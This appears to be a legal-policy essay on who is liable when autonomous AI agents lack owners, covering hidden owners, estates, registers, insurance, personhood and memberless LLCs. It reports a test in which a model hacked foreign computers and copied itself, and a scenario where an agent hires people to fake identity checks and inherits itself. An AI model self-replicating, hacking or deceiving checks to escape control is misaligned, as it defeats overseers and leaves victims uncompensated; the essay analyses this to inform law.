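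AI agents' ability to copy themselves has advanced faster. In a test by Palisade Research, a freely downloadable model called Qwen 3.6 started in the United States, hacked into computers in Canada, Finland and India, and left a working copy in each country. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that each successful hop took about 50 minutes, and that the success rate in such tests rose from 6% to 81% in a year. The target computers all had security flaws for the model to find.

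An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* was less worried, because the most powerful models take up hundreds of gigabytes and need too many resources to spread this way. But Palisade's model was much smaller, and a compressed copy would be only about 15 gigabytes. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic report from October 2026 on whether models could copy themselves without a data centre, so size may be less of an obstacle to copying than it was.

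Earning a steady income looked like the biggest obstacle to an agent operating without an owner. In a test published in late 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard, but agents have improved a great deal since. No documented agent yet appears to combine a reliable income, the ability to copy itself and complete independence from an operator, so the fully ownerless agent is still a projection.

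### When the owner is hiding

A hidden owner is the easiest case legally, because someone still directs the agent or takes its profits, and that person is liable like any other deployer. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, expects some people to hide deliberately. They could make an agent look independent while it secretly sent them its income, and so avoid taxes as well as lawsuits.

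A victim can often sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge to order hosting companies and crypto exchanges to disclose their customer records. The owner will probably want to turn the profits into ordinary money, and exchanges that do this generally have to check their customers' identities. The judge can also try to freeze the money before the owner exchanges it. Agents' payment systems overwhelmingly use dollar-backed tokens, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), so ordering an issuer such as Circle to freeze the tokens should work.

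If the victim finds the owner but cannot prove carelessness, a claim for unjust enrichment may help. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes scholars who would use such claims to make AI developers give up profits made unjustly at other people's expense.

These methods fail against an owner who keeps everything in ether, which has no issuer to freeze it, and rents computers in a country that ignores foreign court orders. Acting quickly also matters because, as *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) stresses, nobody can undo a completed crypto transfer.

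### When the owner has died or dissolved

Hu and Fangting list three ways an agent can lose its owner without anyone intending it. The owner can die, lose the keys, or be a DAO whose members have stopped participating.

When an agent's owner dies, the agent passes to the estate as property. Claims for harm it did before the death can usually be brought against the estate, and an executor who knows about the agent and has the keys could be liable for letting it run on. An owner who has lost the keys can still be sued. A judge can award damages for releasing an agent that nobody could stop without the keys, though an order to stop it would be useless. Members of an abandoned DAO may be liable as partners, but serving papers on them would be harder than in the Ooki case, where activity on the DAO's forum showed that members knew about the lawsuit. Creditors of a dissolved company can often recover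 what it paid out to its shareholders, but only for a limited time.

The main weakness here is the passage of time. If the agent does harm ten years after the estate has closed, the heirs may never have heard of the agent and may owe nothing.

Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, to deal with ownerless agents. Every agent would need a human owner and a named heir. After proof of the owner's death, the heir would have a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody did, verified people would vote on a new keeper, and if too few voted, the agent would pass into common ownership. Hu and Fangting then looked for flaws in their own scheme. Bribed witnesses could declare a living owner dead and take the agents. A transfer triggered by a named person's death could also give somebody a reason to kill them. Wills and life insurance create the same motive, but a court can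 stop a killer from inheriting, whereas a smart contract would complete the transfer unless someone had built in a way to detect the killing.

### When nobody controls it

Someone can still be responsible for an AI agent that nobody controls. A person or company started it, and a court could find that the decision to seal its keys was careless.

The owner is harder to identify when software creates the agent. Fagan imagines a company that tells its AI to make a profit, and the AI, without being asked, sets up a second AI that does business for itself. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns such an AI. Fagan applies the old rule that a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, so the company would own the second AI. He thinks courts could also make the company strictly liable for the harm the second AI causes. This approach works well if records connect the two programs.

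If they don't, Fagan would give an agent on a private server to the server's owner. He would treat one on a rented cloud like a wild animal, which belongs to whoever captures it first, and would offer bounties for agents that are not worth the cost of capture. He accepts that current hacking law is an obstacle, because capturing an agent may mean breaking into someone's account. Liability is another obstacle, because nobody will volunteer to own an agent whose victims are owed $10 million. But if the captor could keep the agent's wallet free of their claims, the victims would lose the only money available. It would be better to pay the bounty from public funds and hold the wallet for the victims.

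A court can order hosts to delete the agent, token issuers to freeze its money and websites to block it. Copies in Canada, Finland and India would each need action in that country. If lawyers took a day to get the first order, an agent that moved every 50 minutes could in theory move about 29 times before they had it. The agent could also keep using immutable contracts, like Tornado Cash's pools. But the large models that make these agents capable run on ordinary computers that somebody owns, so those computers are probably the best place to intervene.

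### Registers and suppliers

Blycha and colleagues would prevent ownerless agents from doing business. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture is a register that ties each AI system to an identified person or company. A separate program checks the agent's actions against legal terms that its owner and any business partners have accepted, and can allow an action, block it or refer it to a human. If the responsible person withdraws the agent's authority, its registered copies lose theirs too. An agent without an owner cannot register, and one that becomes detached from its owner loses its authority.

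Registration depends on other people refusing to deal with unregistered agents, as Blycha and colleagues urge organisations to do. A bank or a large shop might well refuse, but some smart contracts accept every caller. Registration would therefore help most with companies that already intend to obey the law. It would still spare victims the search for an owner and make an unregistered agent look suspicious.

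Registers can also contain false owners. In the last stage of Hu and Fangting's scenario, an agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf, names its own wallet as the heir and inherits itself. Qu and colleagues mention a website, RentaHuman, where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. A victim could at least sue anyone who knowingly posed as an owner, but probably not someone who thought they were doing a harmless errand.

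Governments could instead impose duties like those of banks on companies that supply computing and payments. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual automated purchases of computing and, in sensitive settings, requiring proof that a customer is human. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. After *Cox*, American courts seem unlikely to create such duties, so imposing them would need legislation.

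Qu and colleagues object that central control would make self-funding agents rarer without eliminating them, since an agent can spread across several providers and countries. But criminal law also mostly makes conduct rarer rather than eliminating it. The loss of privacy seems a more serious objection, because every customer would have to give some up so that suppliers could catch a few agents.

### Insurance and deposits

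*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes three ways to compensate victims: a human sponsor could be fully liable, every agent could carry insurance, or each agent could lock up cryptocurrency as a deposit against the harm it does. The paper recommends starting with sponsors but moving gradually to insurance and deposits, because sponsors who fear liability will tightly restrict their agents. Those restrictions are an advantage, however, for anyone worried about ownerless agents.

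Victims can be paid from a deposit without a search for the owner, but only up to the amount deposited. If an agent with a $50,000 deposit causes a $2 million loss, the victims get 2.5 cents on the dollar. Insurance can cover more, but an insurer will want to know who runs the agent and may stop covering one that nobody supervises. Both schemes also need someone to turn away agents that have neither a deposit nor insurance, so they depend on the same gatekeepers as registration.

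### Would it help to make the agent a person?

Legal personhood means being able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have it, so it does not require a mind. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU has dropped the idea, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues for treating AI agents that have outlived their owners like ships. A court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against it directly, even if the owner is abroad or unknown. A court could likewise hold an agent with a wallet liable for its own debts.

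One objection to personhood is that it would protect the people behind the agent. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims might be left suing AI defendants with no assets, while the companies that profit from the AI lose a reason to make it safe. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a proposal open to this objection, in which the AI would carry insurance and its creators would be liable only for egregious conduct.

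Suppose an agent with $100,000 in its wallet causes a $1 million loss, and its careless deployer has $5 million. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim can recover the full $1 million from the deployer. If the agent is the defendant instead of the deployer, the victim gets only $100,000. If the agent has no deployer, the victim gets $100,000 where they might otherwise have got nothing. Legal personhood for agents therefore helps victims when an agent has no owner but protects the owner when there is one, so a hidden owner has a strong incentive to make the agent look ownerless.

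Qu and colleagues propose a sensible compromise in which courts could seize the agent's funds, but anyone who materially enabled or benefited from its deployment would remain liable, especially if they had left out required safeguards. Legal personhood on those terms would do victims little harm, but it may not add much either. American prosecutors already bring forfeiture cases against sums of money without treating the money as a person. A wallet is much harder to seize than a ship, because a judge who declares an agent liable still needs the wallet's key or a token issuer's help. Fagan adds that an agent with legal personality could hide its income in untraceable agents it creates, just as a human owner could.

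Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah forbade its government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood in 2024.

### A company with nobody in it

Those laws may not stop an arrangement that Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has described since 2014. An American corporation needs human directors, but the operating agreement of a limited liability company (LLC) can largely set how the company is run. In Bayern's scheme, which Fagan summarises, someone forms an LLC, signs an operating agreement requiring the company to follow a particular program's decisions, and then withdraws as its only member. If the LLC survives without members, it can own property and make contracts on the program's instructions, because the LLC is a legal person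 even though the program is not.

It is unclear whether an LLC can survive without members. Under a model act that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But this deadline is not among the rules that the act bars an operating agreement from changing, so the agreement could arguably remove it. New York's statute allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets. Fagan thinks an LLC is more likely to work than a partnership, but still considers entities without human managers probably unlawful. A court could easily agree, since legislators who allowed time to replace a lost member were probably not trying to create companies that nobody owns. No court appears to have decided the question. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would settle it there by forbidding AI systems to own property or manage companies.

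Bayern's LLC would suit a victim better than an anonymous wallet because it would have a name and a registered agent to accept legal papers, but a judgment against it would reach only its own assets. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) accepts corporate structures for AI as long as any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules for other companies. Under those rules, the founder would still be liable for their own carelessness in choosing the program, and a judge could hold them liable for the LLC's debts if they had set it up without money in order to cheat creditors. The court would first have to identify the founder, and some states do not require an LLC to name its members when it registers.
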